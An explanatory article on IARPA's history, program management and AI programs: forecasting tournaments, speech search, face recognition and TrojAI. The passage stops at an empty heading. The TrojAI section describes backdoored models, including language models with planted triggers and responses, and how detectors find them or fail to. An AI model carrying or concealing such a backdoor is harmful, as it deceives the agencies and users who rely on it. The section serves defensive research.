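# IARPA and its artificial intelligence programs

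## What IARPA is and how it runs a program

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence community, the group of agencies that includes the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). It belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates those agencies. IARPA pays universities and companies to work on a technical problem for three to five years, makes them compete, and pays outside bodies to test what they build. Much of the work is in artificial intelligence, including speech recognition, translation, face recognition and the detection of AI models that have been tampered with. In an overview briefing, IARPA (2017) also listed programs on polygraphs, quiet drones and superconducting computers.

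IARPA does not run intelligence operations or deploy technology. On its website, IARPA describes its job as helping research results reach its "customers", the intelligence agencies, which then decide whether to turn them into something their staff can use. IARPA calls this handover "transition". A program can meet every technical target and still have no practical effect if no agency adopts its results.

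### Why the agencies wanted a DARPA

IARPA was modeled on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the Pentagon set up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. DARPA was meant to take on important work that would otherwise go undone because it fit nobody's mission. Intelligence officials saw a similar gap in their own community, where each agency's research served its current needs. In April 2007, Mike McConnell, then director of national intelligence, launched a 100-day plan that included a proposal to fill this gap. According to *"Darpa for Spies" Takes Shape* (2007), the new body would work in the "white space" between agencies and on "blue sky" ideas too distant for agencies busy with operations. In its own history, IARPA also cites the September 11 attacks and the wish to avoid being surprised again.

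A similar agency already existed. In 1998 the Director of Central Intelligence and the Defense Department had created the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), also modeled on DARPA, with headquarters at the NSA's base in Fort Meade, Maryland. The Associated Press reported that it had a staff of eight in 2004. ARDA later became the Disruptive Technology Office, and by April 2007 its chief scientist was presenting it as part of ODNI (Persons 2007, *Game Changing Technologies*). IARPA then absorbed it along with research units from the CIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Defense One's *The future of intelligence* (2008). IARPA therefore began partly as a reorganization, but it was new for a single research agency to answer to ODNI, the office above all the other intelligence agencies.

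Accounts date IARPA's founding to 2006 or 2007, and the agency has published both years. In 2020 its website gave 2006, while its current history gives 2007. Both years are defensible, since ODNI authorized the agency in 2006 but the remaining steps came in 2007. McConnell's plan followed in April, operations began on October 1, and IARPA absorbed the Disruptive Technology Office in December. *Quantum Leaps*, a 2016 Trajectory Magazine feature on the agency, describes IARPA as "conceived" in 2006 and "officially stood up" in 2007.

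### Directors, offices and money

Steven Nixon and Tim Murphy ran IARPA at first as acting heads. In January 2008 McConnell announced Lisa Porter as the first permanent director (ODNI, *DNI Names First Director of IARPA*, 2008). She had worked at DARPA and then led aeronautics research at NASA.

| Director | In office |
| --- | --- |
| Lisa Porter | 2008–2012 |
| Peter Highnam | 2012–2015 |
| Jason Matheny | August 2015–2018 |
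| Stacey Dixon | September 2018–June 2019 |
| Catherine Marsh | November 2019–April 2024 |
| Richard "Rick" Muller | April 2024–December 2025 |
| Russell Miller | since December 2025 |

The last two names, Muller and Miller, belong to different people, though "Miller" can look like a misprint for "Muller" and some reference works still list Muller as head. Muller came from Sandia National Laboratories, according to ODNI's *DNI Haines Welcomes Dr. Richard Muller as IARPA Director* (2024). IARPA's *Leadership* page lists Miller as the present director and Jack Cooper, a mathematician and former program manager, as deputy since August 2026.

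IARPA's directors have tended to reorganize the agency. In 2013, its *Organization* page listed three offices. Incisive Analysis tried to get more out of existing information, Smart Collection tried to improve the information coming in, and Safe and Secure Operations dealt with adversaries' technology that could threaten work on networks. A fourth, the Office for Anticipating Surprise, later took on forecasting. Matheny then abolished the offices so that program managers dealt directly with him, and Marsh created the two that exist now. Rob Rahmer, whom Marsh put in charge of one of them, explained in *High-Risk/High-Payoff Part 1*, an episode of IARPA's podcast, that without a layer of management between program managers and the director, decisions had to wait for the director. IARPA had also lost staff when it moved from College Park to Bethesda in 2019, and the pandemic then made hiring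 even harder.

According to IARPA's *High-Risk High-Payoff Research* page, today's Office of Analysis works on extracting insight from large, unreliable data in time for analysts to use it, and the Office of Collection develops sensors, ways to transmit data, and ways to reach previously inaccessible sources. IARPA's language and video programs have mostly been on the analysis side. In a 2026 job posting, ODNI called IARPA an "independent activity" aligned with the Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies.

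The government classifies IARPA's total budget and some of its programs. Matheny told Trajectory Magazine that a typical unclassified program spent about $2.5 million a year on testing, which was about a quarter of its budget. That implies roughly $10 million a year per program, or $30–50 million over a full run. Some programs cost more. In 2016 a single consortium signed a $21 million contract for MICrONS, a brain-mapping program. The closest public figure to a total is for ARDA, which was spending about $100 million a year in 2003, a former official told the *New York Times*. That figure is a weak guide to IARPA's budget, because IARPA merged ARDA's successor with two other units. Since most of the research is unclassified, outsiders can check individual results fairly well, but they can't work out what the agency as a whole delivers per dollar.

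### Choosing the problem

A program begins with a program manager. IARPA recruits managers from universities, companies, national laboratories and other agencies, partly on the basis of a program they propose to run. They serve for three to five years, about as long as a program lasts, so many of them inherit somebody else's program and leave their own to a successor. This turnover reduces continuity, but it brings in recent expertise and managers who have less reason to defend a failing project to protect their careers. Highnam used to warn them against funding their "pet rocks".

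The pitch has to answer the Heilmeier questions, which take their name from George Heilmeier, a former DARPA director. Rahmer went through them in his IARPA interview, roughly as follows:

1. What are you trying to do? The answer must also show why this is an intelligence problem, since a military one would belong to DARPA.
2. Who does it today, and what limits them? The manager has to cover the published literature as well as classified tools. Rahmer would pull some of the cited papers himself when a claim looked odd.
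3. What is new in the approach, and why now? The building blocks must already exist somewhere, perhaps in another field.
4. Who cares? The use cases are usually classified, and under Marsh the agencies that might use the result had to be on board by the time of the pitch.
5. What will it cost, how long will it take, what could go wrong, and how will anyone measure progress?

Deciding how ambitious a program should be is hard. When Rahmer was preparing his own pitch, a senior colleague told him to look for people who thought the idea was impossible and for people who thought they were already doing it. A good problem lies between the two. If DARPA turns out to have done the work a few years earlier, IARPA stops developing the program. A portfolio that is too easy is harder to spot, because it looks successful. Matheny thought IARPA's portfolio was too easy in 2017. He said that 70% of its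 work was transferring to agencies and that the figure should be 50%, according to Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017).

In the same talk, Matheny said research shows that putting experts in a room is one of the worst ways to choose what to fund, since the loudest or most senior person often wins. He preferred anonymous proposals or a plain average of separate scores. IARPA's own pitch process, as Rahmer describes it, is quite different. The person pitching is known to the reviewers and faces many objections over many rounds, and then the director decides. This process probably improves the plan, but it is less clear that it picks the best one.

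When nobody knows if an idea can work, a manager can first pay for a "seedling". IARPA's *Seedlings* page describes these as studies of nine to twelve months, costing under $1 million, that take an idea "from disbelief to doubt". That is little money next to a program of $30 million or more, but the study can take up a third of a short-term manager's time in the job. Skipping a seedling that the idea needed is still the more expensive mistake, because the flaw then surfaces when several teams are under contract and all stuck on the same problem. If the manager only lacks knowledge of the field, a request for information, which asks researchers to describe the state of the art, may be enough.

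### Writing the call and picking the teams

Shortly before the formal call for proposals, IARPA holds a proposers' day, where the manager presents the plan to potential bidders and hears what they think of it. If the plan can still change, bidders can usefully point out that a target is unreachable or that the necessary data don't exist. But they also have an interest in easier targets and in the methods they already own, so a manager who listens too much ends up with a target they could have met anyway. Finishing the plan beforehand makes that pressure easier to resist, but it turns the day into an announcement, and a manager who listens too little will probably receive few bids.

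The call for proposals is a broad agency announcement (BAA). It states the problem, phases, metrics and targets, and outsiders can later check the program's claims against it. The choice of metric is probably the most important part. According to Rahmer, managers often start with metrics from the research literature and then add operational ones from the agencies. The research metrics allow comparison with published work, while the operational ones are closer to what an analyst would notice. For example, a search tool can score well on average and still give its user too many false alarms. Signs of a poor choice are that teams meet the target but no agency wants the tool, or that the manager has to replace the metric partway through, as happened in TrojAI, the program on tampered AI models. Replacing a bad metric can be the right decision, but results can then no longer be checked against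 the original target.

A target also needs a baseline, the existing method to beat. In IARPA's interview *High-Risk/High-Payoff Part 2*, Rahmer said that an agency may supply one from the tools it already uses. That comparison is more meaningful than one with a published system, though outsiders may be unable to check it.

IARPA then normally funds several teams on the same problem. A single team would have more money and could go deeper, but if it failed, it would be hard to tell whether the method was bad or the problem was out of reach. If four teams with different methods fail at the same point, the difficulty of the problem is the more likely cause. This only works if the methods differ. If the manager has picked four versions of one idea, their scores tend to rise and stall together. IARPA has been able to make the awards through contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and other transaction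 agreements, which are flexible prototype contracts that it turned to in 2026 after the previous year's cuts at ODNI.

A program can fail because of a data problem that nobody notices at this stage. Rahmer's own program, CAUSE, tried to forecast cyberattacks from unconventional signals, and it needed records of actual attacks to score the forecasts. His plan for getting them failed, as did two backup plans. Some of the program's scores were also below target. Rahmer thought the teams might have raised those, but without the records nobody could tell a good forecast from a bad one. He recommended closing the program early, and Matheny agreed. Rahmer concluded that bidders should bring data they can share with rival teams, and he wrote this into several later programs. The rule spreads the risk, but it presumably also favors bidders who already have data.

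### Tests, cuts and transition

Programs run in phases, and the targets rise with each phase. Rahmer told IARPA that agencies tend to propose metrics that look about a year ahead, and that IARPA then adds stretch goals, which he called "very, very difficult". A steep early target quickly exposes a hopeless approach, though it may also eliminate a slow one that would have worked. If every team meets the first phase's target easily, the target was too low. The rest of the field also keeps advancing during a program, which matters a lot for AI. Rahmer said that industry sometimes overtakes at least part of a program before it ends. A team can then meet its target and still have built something worse than what is already on sale.

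A separate test and evaluation team, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a national laboratory, scores the systems. It runs sequestered tests, which use data that the competing teams never see. People who can see the test tune their system to it, often without meaning to, and the score no longer predicts how the system will perform on new data. Forecasting programs have the same protection because the answers don't exist yet. Matheny told Government Executive that his grantees were "not in the history-predicting business of most social scientists".

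Testing is expensive. Matheny put it at a quarter of the budget, and Rahmer at between a quarter and a third. The same money could pay for another team or two. Rahmer defends the expense by saying that the agencies want the testing, because it shows them where a tool works and where it fails, and leaves them less testing to do themselves. He also conceded that data in real operations differ from the test data. A badly designed test therefore tends to go unnoticed until a system with excellent scores reaches an agency and its scores drop.

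Every six months the director reviews each program and decides whether to keep funding it. Rahmer said managers often plead for a team or a program they believe in when "the data says otherwise". Money saved by a cut can go to another program or to better tests. Cutting early saves more money, but it can also end the work of a team whose method needs two years to succeed. A wide gap between the best and worst scores that lasts for several phases, with every team still funded, suggests that the manager has waited too long. In 2016 Matheny estimated for Trajectory Magazine that about 20% of programs and up to half of individual research efforts end without a solution.

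The last stage is transition to government partners, although work on it starts at the pitch. IARPA wants problems that several agencies share, since a single agency can use its own research budget. The risk is that the resulting tool is somewhat useful to all of them but not useful enough for any of them to install. According to IARPA's 2017 briefing, over 70% of completed research had transitioned to government partners. Rahmer told IARPA that agencies take many technologies that missed their final targets, because these are still better than what the agencies have. He also counted a single component as a transition and spoke of "data transitions". These transitions are useful, but they mean that a program can miss its own targets and still count as having transitioned, so the 70% figure is not a success rate. How agencies then use the results is often secret.

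### How the model differs from DARPA's

Bonvillian, in *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones*, treats the two agencies as closely comparable, and the family resemblance is strong: Heilmeier's questions, managers on short terms, a tolerance for failure. DARPA's managers turn over a little faster, with two-year appointments that can stretch to four, according to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*

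DARPA works for the Defense Department, while IARPA works for the whole intelligence community. IARPA's 2017 customer list included the CIA, the Treasury and the Coast Guard. DARPA is also larger, though it is unclear by how much because IARPA's budget is secret. IARPA's staff present its spending on independent testing as a hallmark of the agency. That may well be fair, but NIST has scored DARPA programs too, so the difference is probably one of degree.

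A more important difference between IARPA and DARPA may be what happens at the end of a program. *The DARPA Model* describes DARPA as rejecting the "hand-off" approach of most innovation agencies and helping to develop its breakthroughs toward final products. IARPA is designed to hand off its work. It can involve the CIA or the NSA from the first day, but they are responsible for the last step.

### Four questions for any program

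Terms like "breakthrough" and "transitioned" are too vague for comparing programs. Four narrower questions work better, and readers can usually answer at least the first three from the public record.

1. Did IARPA set the target in advance? A target that someone picks after seeing the results is no target. The BAA normally settles this, and any later change of metric needs a reason that doesn't depend on the scores.
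2. Was the test blind? The teams should not have seen the test data, and someone with no stake in the outcome should have done the scoring.
3. Did the result hold on new data? This asks for more than blindness. A hidden test can come from the same source as the training data, with the same cameras or the same kind of text, and a system may pass it and then fail on anything else.
4. Did anyone adopt it? The best evidence is a named user and a named use. A bare statement that a result "transitioned" counts for less, and for classified work it may be all there is.

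## Forecasting, speech, translation and face recognition

From 2010 to 2015 IARPA paid university-based teams to compete at forecasting world events. The program, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), does well on three of the four questions. IARPA set the targets in advance, nobody could see the answers because the events had not happened yet, and the teams had new events to forecast every year. ACE does much worse on adoption, because the agencies now have good evidence on how to forecast but have made very little use of it.

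### The tournament and its score

Analysts often have to estimate the probability of events that have too few precedents for statistical analysis. IARPA's call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), cited research in which a simple average of many independent forecasts beat both single experts and groups of experts who discussed their forecasts. IARPA wanted a method that would beat the simple average, which few methods had ever done.

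Five teams received the same questions, about a hundred a year, such as whether a given country would default on its debt. Each team recruited its own volunteers, combined their answers however it liked and submitted a forecast every day. The baseline was the plain average of the forecasts from a separate group that the government's test team would recruit. The teams had to beat it by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second, 50% in the third and more than 50% in the fourth.

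The main measure was the Brier score, which is a measure of error, so lower is better. In its two-sided form it adds the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no". A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores

(0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08

if it happens, and

(0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28

if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 2, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Exaggeration doesn't pay. If you believe the chance is *p* but report *q*, your expected score is 2*p*(1 − *q*)² + 2(1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. The evaluators averaged scores over all the days a question was open, so a team that reached the right answer early did better than one that reached it the day before.

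Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, calculates that a forecaster who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.32. That was roughly the middle of the field.

### What the winning team did

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. Because it ran experiments during the tournament, the evidence about why it won is better than usual. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The project randomly assigned them to different kinds of training and ways of working.

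The training took about 45 minutes. The better version taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Volunteers then worked alone, worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, traded in prediction markets, or joined online teams of up to 25 people who shared news and criticized each other's reasoning. Teams were more accurate than people who only saw others' forecasts, who were more accurate than people who saw none.

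In the second year the project took the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people, and put them in five teams of their own. It called them superforecasters. These are the second-year Brier scores that Mellers and colleagues report for questions open at least a month, by when people made their forecasts:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
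| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in the last week. Training helped people less if they were already in teams. The superforecasters' lead wasn't just luck, since about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, according to Kokotajlo. But they weren't randomly assigned. They were talented people working with other talented people under a flattering title, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. It's impossible to tell from the experiment how much each of these factors contributed to their lead.

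The forecasters could still all be wrong on the same question. One question, opened in September 2011, asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at around 20% and gradually lowered their estimates. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than untrained people working alone.

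The last step was to combine thousands of forecasts into one. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, tried three adjustments to the plain average. They gave more weight to people who did well on tests of intelligence, knowledge and numeracy, discounted old forecasts, typically over a couple of days, and pushed the resulting average away from 50%, toward 0% or 100%.

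The push looks like cheating, but there is a good reason for it. Suppose half the crowd knows that an event is 90% likely and the other half knows nothing and says 50%. The average is 70%, which is too timid, because the ignorant half has diluted the information without contradicting it. The correction raises the odds to a power *a*:

*p*′ = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

Ungar and colleagues used values of *a* between 3 and 4. With *a* = 3, an average of 70% becomes about 93%. The best value depends on the crowd. If everyone has already shared what they know and agrees on 70%, raising the average only makes the forecast overconfident.

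Of the three adjustments, this one helped most and the test-based weights helped least. That result counts slightly against IARPA's original idea, since its call had singled out weighting people by what is known about them as promising. The project later weighted people by their past accuracy, a more direct guide. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes gains of roughly 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, to training, and to teams and markets, and another 35% over plain averaging to the statistical method.

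### How big the margin was

Tetlock and colleagues put the project's best method 60% ahead of the control group and 40% ahead of the other teams. Kokotajlo gives the team's margin over the control group as 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. A government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, gives about 70%. All of these are far above the targets of 20% and 35%, and above the third-year target.

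It is less clear who was in the control group. IARPA's call describes people recruited by the government's test team, while Tetlock and colleagues describe forecasters randomly assigned to work alone without training, who seem to have come from the project's own pool. Ungar and colleagues show the plain average of another control pool alongside that of their own and call the other pool "less good (or less involved)". If the comparison was with an outside group like that, part of the margin came from recruiting better people. An agency using the method with its existing analysts would not get that part.

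The figures for the losing teams are also hard to reconcile. If the project's error was 60% below the control's and 40% below a typical rival's, that rival was about a third better than the control, enough to meet the first-year target and nearly enough for the second. But according to the case study, the project's improvement was greater than that of the other four teams combined, which would put the average rival's improvement below 18%. The rivals may have varied a lot, or the comparisons may have used different years. Either way, IARPA's 20% target was probably not easy to meet.

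Recruitment problems also hurt Good Judgment's rivals. Forecasting took about an hour a week, and according to the case study, four of the five teams struggled to find and keep enough people. Good Judgment gave its volunteers a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards, regardless of their accuracy, and kept them interested with feedback and leaderboards. The contest's results therefore depended partly on how well each team recruited and managed volunteers.

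Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues note in *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model* that the other four teams were cut after the second year. Cutting them was reasonable with a gap that large, but it left the last two years without a rival team. Some of the eliminated teams' ideas survived, including a way of separating forecasters who improve a crowd's estimate from those who free-ride on it.

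### Did amateurs beat analysts with secrets?

The evidence people usually cite does not fully support the most famous claim about ACE, which is that its amateurs beat professional analysts who could read classified information. David Ignatius made the claim in the *Washington Post* in November 2013, writing that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for such analysts.

It comes from a prediction market that IARPA and another ODNI office launched in 2010 on the intelligence community's classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a chance of about 60%. This one used points instead of money. Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and his colleagues compared its forecasts with Good Judgment's on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler,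 who both work for Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's work, report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

They also concede that the study was not a test of superforecasters. The winning method drew on both ordinary volunteers and superforecasters. The study in its final form also cannot be the source of Ignatius's figure, because fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when his article appeared.

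The bigger problem is that the two sides combined their forecasts differently. Good Judgment used its weighted and sharpened average, while the analysts had a market with few traders. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of the evidence, points out that when Good Judgment's volunteers also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts. The plain average of the volunteers did notably worse than the analysts' market. The researchers had also picked the winning method after seeing the results, though several other methods came within 2% of it.

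The study is good evidence that Good Judgment's way of combining forecasts beat a thin prediction market, but it does little to show that amateurs know better than analysts. Christian Ruhl observed in a comment on the review that a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been using the market to guess the price of the ruble, so the study may not even have tested expertise.

Comparing the two groups using the same method would settle the argument. IARPA's call included a plan for something close to this in the fourth year, when the agency would run the winning software with intelligence analysts as the forecasters.

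*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the analysts' market with the agencies' ordinary written reports by posting 99 forecasts from 41 reports on the market. The reports used words instead of numbers, so experienced analysts had to read them and supply the probabilities. The market was more accurate. But the accuracy of those readers' numbers varied widely, and readers who were better forecasters themselves reportedly made the reports look more accurate. *Too Soon to Tell If the US Intelligence Community Prediction Market Is More Accurate Than Intelligence Reports* (2019) adds that the market's users had chosen to take part and received regular feedback, so they were probably not typical analysts. The market may well be more accurate, but it is hard to tell by how much from this comparison.

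### Why the agencies barely used it

The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people and closed when its funding ran out in 2020. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes how the National Intelligence Council, which writes the community's joint assessments, took over the market and then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was not a research agency's job. One person interviewed for the paper estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates had ever cited the market.

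ACE's own methods fared no better. The agencies circulated Good Judgment's training material, but none of the 25 officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include the results of its polls in a finished report.

Of those interviewed about why the crowd forecasting tools were not adopted, 60% pointed to bureaucratic politics, 56% to a lack of interest in numerical probabilities and 48% to ignorance of how accurate the tools were. Only 8% blamed difficulty of use or lack of transparency. The sample is small, and most of the people in it already had some connection to crowd forecasting, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Still, the scarcity of complaints about the software suggests that the main obstacles lay elsewhere. A better algorithm would not have won over a senior analyst who didn't want a crowd of juniors to outvote them, or a policymaker who had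 no use for numerical probabilities.

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment told Popular Science, in *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, that the company's forecasts add little when public information is scarce, for example when leaders decide on the basis of classified data. That is a large limitation for an intelligence agency, but there is still a decent case for trying again, since a pilot is cheap and the research already exists. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Collaborative Intelligence*, has urged ODNI to resume the work with a new pilot program.

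IARPA's later Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) combined human forecasters with statistical models. There was good reason to think this might work, because simple extrapolations of past trends had beaten all the groups of human experts in a tournament that Tetlock ran before ACE, as Kokotajlo recounts. Models are strongest with long series of data, such as oil prices, while people are more useful for one-off events such as a resignation. It is difficult to show that the combination beats people alone. The comparison needs the same crowd and the same averaging method with and without the models, or it will repeat the mistake made in the contest between amateurs and analysts.

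### Searching speech and text in unfamiliar languages

Two IARPA programs, Babel and MATERIAL, worked on ways to help analysts find the few minutes that matter in hundreds of hours of recordings when nobody in the office speaks the language.

Babel focused on keyword search in languages with little transcribed speech. A speech recognizer learns from recordings paired with transcripts, which are plentiful for English and scarce for most languages. A recognizer trained on little data makes many mistakes, so a search of only its single best transcript will miss many mentions of the keyword. A better system keeps several possible transcriptions of each stretch of audio, searches all of them and reports a hit when a match's confidence score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more real mentions but also produces more false alarms.

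The usual measure of this trade-off is term-weighted value:

term-weighted value = 1 − miss rate − (weight × false-alarm rate)

A perfect system scores 1, and one that returns nothing scores 0. The weight on false alarms has to be large because they have so many chances to occur, normally counted as one per second of speech. With a weight of 1,000, a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 0.0001 (one false alarm in a little under three hours), the score is 1 − 0.3 − (1,000 × 0.0001) = 0.6.

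The measure averages over keywords, so a rare name counts as much as a common word. If a name occurs twice in ten hours of recordings, missing one occurrence lowers the score for that name by 0.5, while a false alarm lowers it by only about 0.03. This suits an analyst who would rather check a few bad hits than miss an important call. But a system with a respectable score of 0.6 can still miss nearly a third of the mentions. Such a system is useful for deciding what to listen to first, but an empty search doesn't show that nobody said the name.

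The MATERIAL program (Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in Any Language) aimed to develop systems that take a query in English, find relevant speech and text in a foreign language, and show in English why each item is relevant. IARPA wanted developers to build these systems with little training data and without expertise in the language. It also ran a public challenge, OpenCLIR, on finding Swahili speech and text with English queries.

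For recordings, such a system may have to transcribe the speech, translate it, rank the results and summarize them, and errors accumulate at each step. If the recognizer catches 80% of the important words and the translator gets 80% of those right, only 64% are translated correctly. The summary is the riskiest part because a user who can't read the original has no other way to judge it, and is less likely to notice errors in a fluent summary than in a garbled one. A good test therefore scores the search engine and also checks whether an English speaker, reading only the summaries, picks out the right documents.

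### Recognizing faces without a pose

The Janus program worked on face recognition in ordinary photographs and video, such as street footage, where people may be moving, turned away or in shadow, unlike in a passport photo. Its test sets, the IARPA Janus Benchmarks (IJB), used such unposed images and let a system combine several pictures of the same person, which helps when no single picture is good.

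A face recognition system gives each pair of faces a similarity score and declares a match above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the share of true matches that a system finds, but it also makes the system wrongly accept more pairs of different people. Testers therefore compare the share of true matches each system finds at the same false-match rate, which is the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts.

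The fixed false match rate has to suit the use. One false match in 10,000 comparisons is fine for checking whether a traveler matches a passport, but in a search of a million faces it produces about a hundred false matches each time. A system can therefore improve a great deal on a benchmark and still be dangerous as the basis for an arrest.

Another objection is that software that works on unposed faces can identify people without their cooperation or knowledge, whether they are protesters or suspects. People usually know when they pose for an official photograph. Better accuracy doesn't answer this objection and may strengthen it. IARPA only funds research, and other agencies decide how to use it. But when IARPA chooses a problem, it also chooses which kinds of surveillance become easier, so it makes sense to discuss limits on use when a program begins, before an agency has a working system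 and a reason to keep it.

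## Detecting tampered AI, identifying authors, mapping the brain and protecting chips

An agency that adopts an AI tool, such as a face recognizer, usually gets the model from someone else, and anyone who handled it earlier could have planted a trojan in it. A trojan is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Ordinary testing rarely finds trojans because testers don't know the trigger. In 2020 IARPA started TrojAI, a program that paid teams to detect tampered models after training, without relying on the original training data.

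### TrojAI's tests and the metric that misfired

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, describes how NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models classified images, processed text, steered simulated agents or looked for malware. The program added large language models near the end.

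In each round, NIST published one set of models for the teams to learn from and kept a test set on its own machines. It usually kept a holdout set as well. Teams could submit a new detector about every 12 hours, so in principle they could have used their scores to tune it to the test models. A detector tuned that way would have done worse on the holdout set than on the test set. The testers checked for this in an image round from February 2021. The detectors often did better on the public models than on the hidden ones, but not clearly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams do not seem to have tuned them to the test set.

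Detectors were less reliable when the testers ran them on models from other rounds. One team's detectors did well on the image models of December 2020 and poorly on those from the rounds just before and after. Another team's detectors got better with each round at handling models from other rounds.

TrojAI originally scored detectors by cross-entropy, under which a single overconfident mistake could ruin a good detector's average. A detector gives each model a probability *p* of being tampered with, and its penalty is −ln(*p*) if the model is tampered with and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is clean. A probability of 50% always brings a penalty of 0.69. If the model is clean, a probability of 90% brings a penalty of 2.3, and a probability of 100% brings an infinite one. The Brier score, by contrast, limits the penalty for any one forecast. The early detectors were often on the right side of 50% but gave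 poor probabilities, and teams spent a lot of time adjusting these, for example by never letting them get close to 0% or 100%.

The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main metric. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The change was reasonable because the teams' effort was going into something other than detection. But a detector that gave every clean model a 97% probability of tampering and every tampered model 98% would score 1.0. An agency with a single model to check has nothing to rank it against, so it still needs a probability it can trust or a sensible cutoff.

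### Two ways to find a trojan

Weight analysis uses only the weights, the numbers inside a model. A team collects models that it knows to be clean or tampered, finds which statistics of the weights differ between the two groups, and trains a classifier on them. Checking another model is then quick. But the method needs a good collection of examples, and in a large model the traces of a trojan can be too faint to detect. It also doesn't identify the trigger, so the team has only a suspicion to take to the supplier.

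Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model's misbehavior. The detector searches for a small change that makes the model go wrong when applied to many different inputs. Such a change may be the trigger, or it may be a weakness that nobody planted. The search takes much more computing, and it can miss a complicated trigger because it assumes that the trigger is small and consistent.

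Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably more successful than weight analysis, especially as models grew, but the results varied a lot by task. In the September 2022 round, which used models that classify street signs, a simple classifier of the models' weights reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99, while a trigger-inversion method reached 0.86. In the February 2023 round, which used object detectors, the same kind of weight classifier reached only 0.52, while trigger inversion reached 0.93.

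For language models, a team led by Purdue University searched for the planted response instead of the trigger. A model that has memorized a fixed response tends to continue it with unusual confidence once given the first word. The detector therefore tries every word in the model's vocabulary as the first word and looks for such a continuation.

This detector was one of four that scored a perfect 1.0 in the language-model round of April 2024. But the test set had only 12 models, and every trojan in it fired more than 95% of the time. The testers then tried the four detectors on 12 other models whose trojans fired less reliably. The detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was about chance. An unreliable trojan may still be enough for an attacker if thousands of people use the model.

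However, unreliable trojans aren't always harder to find. When the testers ran a similar experiment on the August 2023 question-answering models, the median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05.

### What TrojAI left unsolved

Some teams tried to remove trojans instead of just finding them. The testers scored a repair by multiplying the share of the trojan's success it eliminated by the share of normal accuracy it preserved. If a trigger works every time before the repair and 20% of the time afterward, and accuracy drops from 90% to 81%, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. On image classifiers, pruning the weights scored 0.52, while a method from SRI International scored at least 0.94. SRI's method had learned from 144 models known to have been tampered with, which a real buyer is unlikely to have. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because defenders can't be certain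 that a repaired model is clean.

Models can also develop something like a trojan without any attacker. If the cows in the training pictures always stand on grass, a model may learn to identify cows by the grass, and somebody can later exploit that shortcut. These "natural" trojans often set off the detectors. An investigator looking for a saboteur would consider that a false alarm, but an engineer deciding whether to deploy the model may find it just as useful as detecting a planted trojan.

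The report calls large language models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods obsolete. The four perfect scores were on the April 2024 models, which had fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses, while newer attacks can use a topic or the course of a conversation as the trigger. The program's largest models had nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion among the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all. The scores are therefore good evidence about one kind of trojan in fairly small models, but weak evidence about the models that agencies are most likely to want now.

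### Identifying and disguising authors

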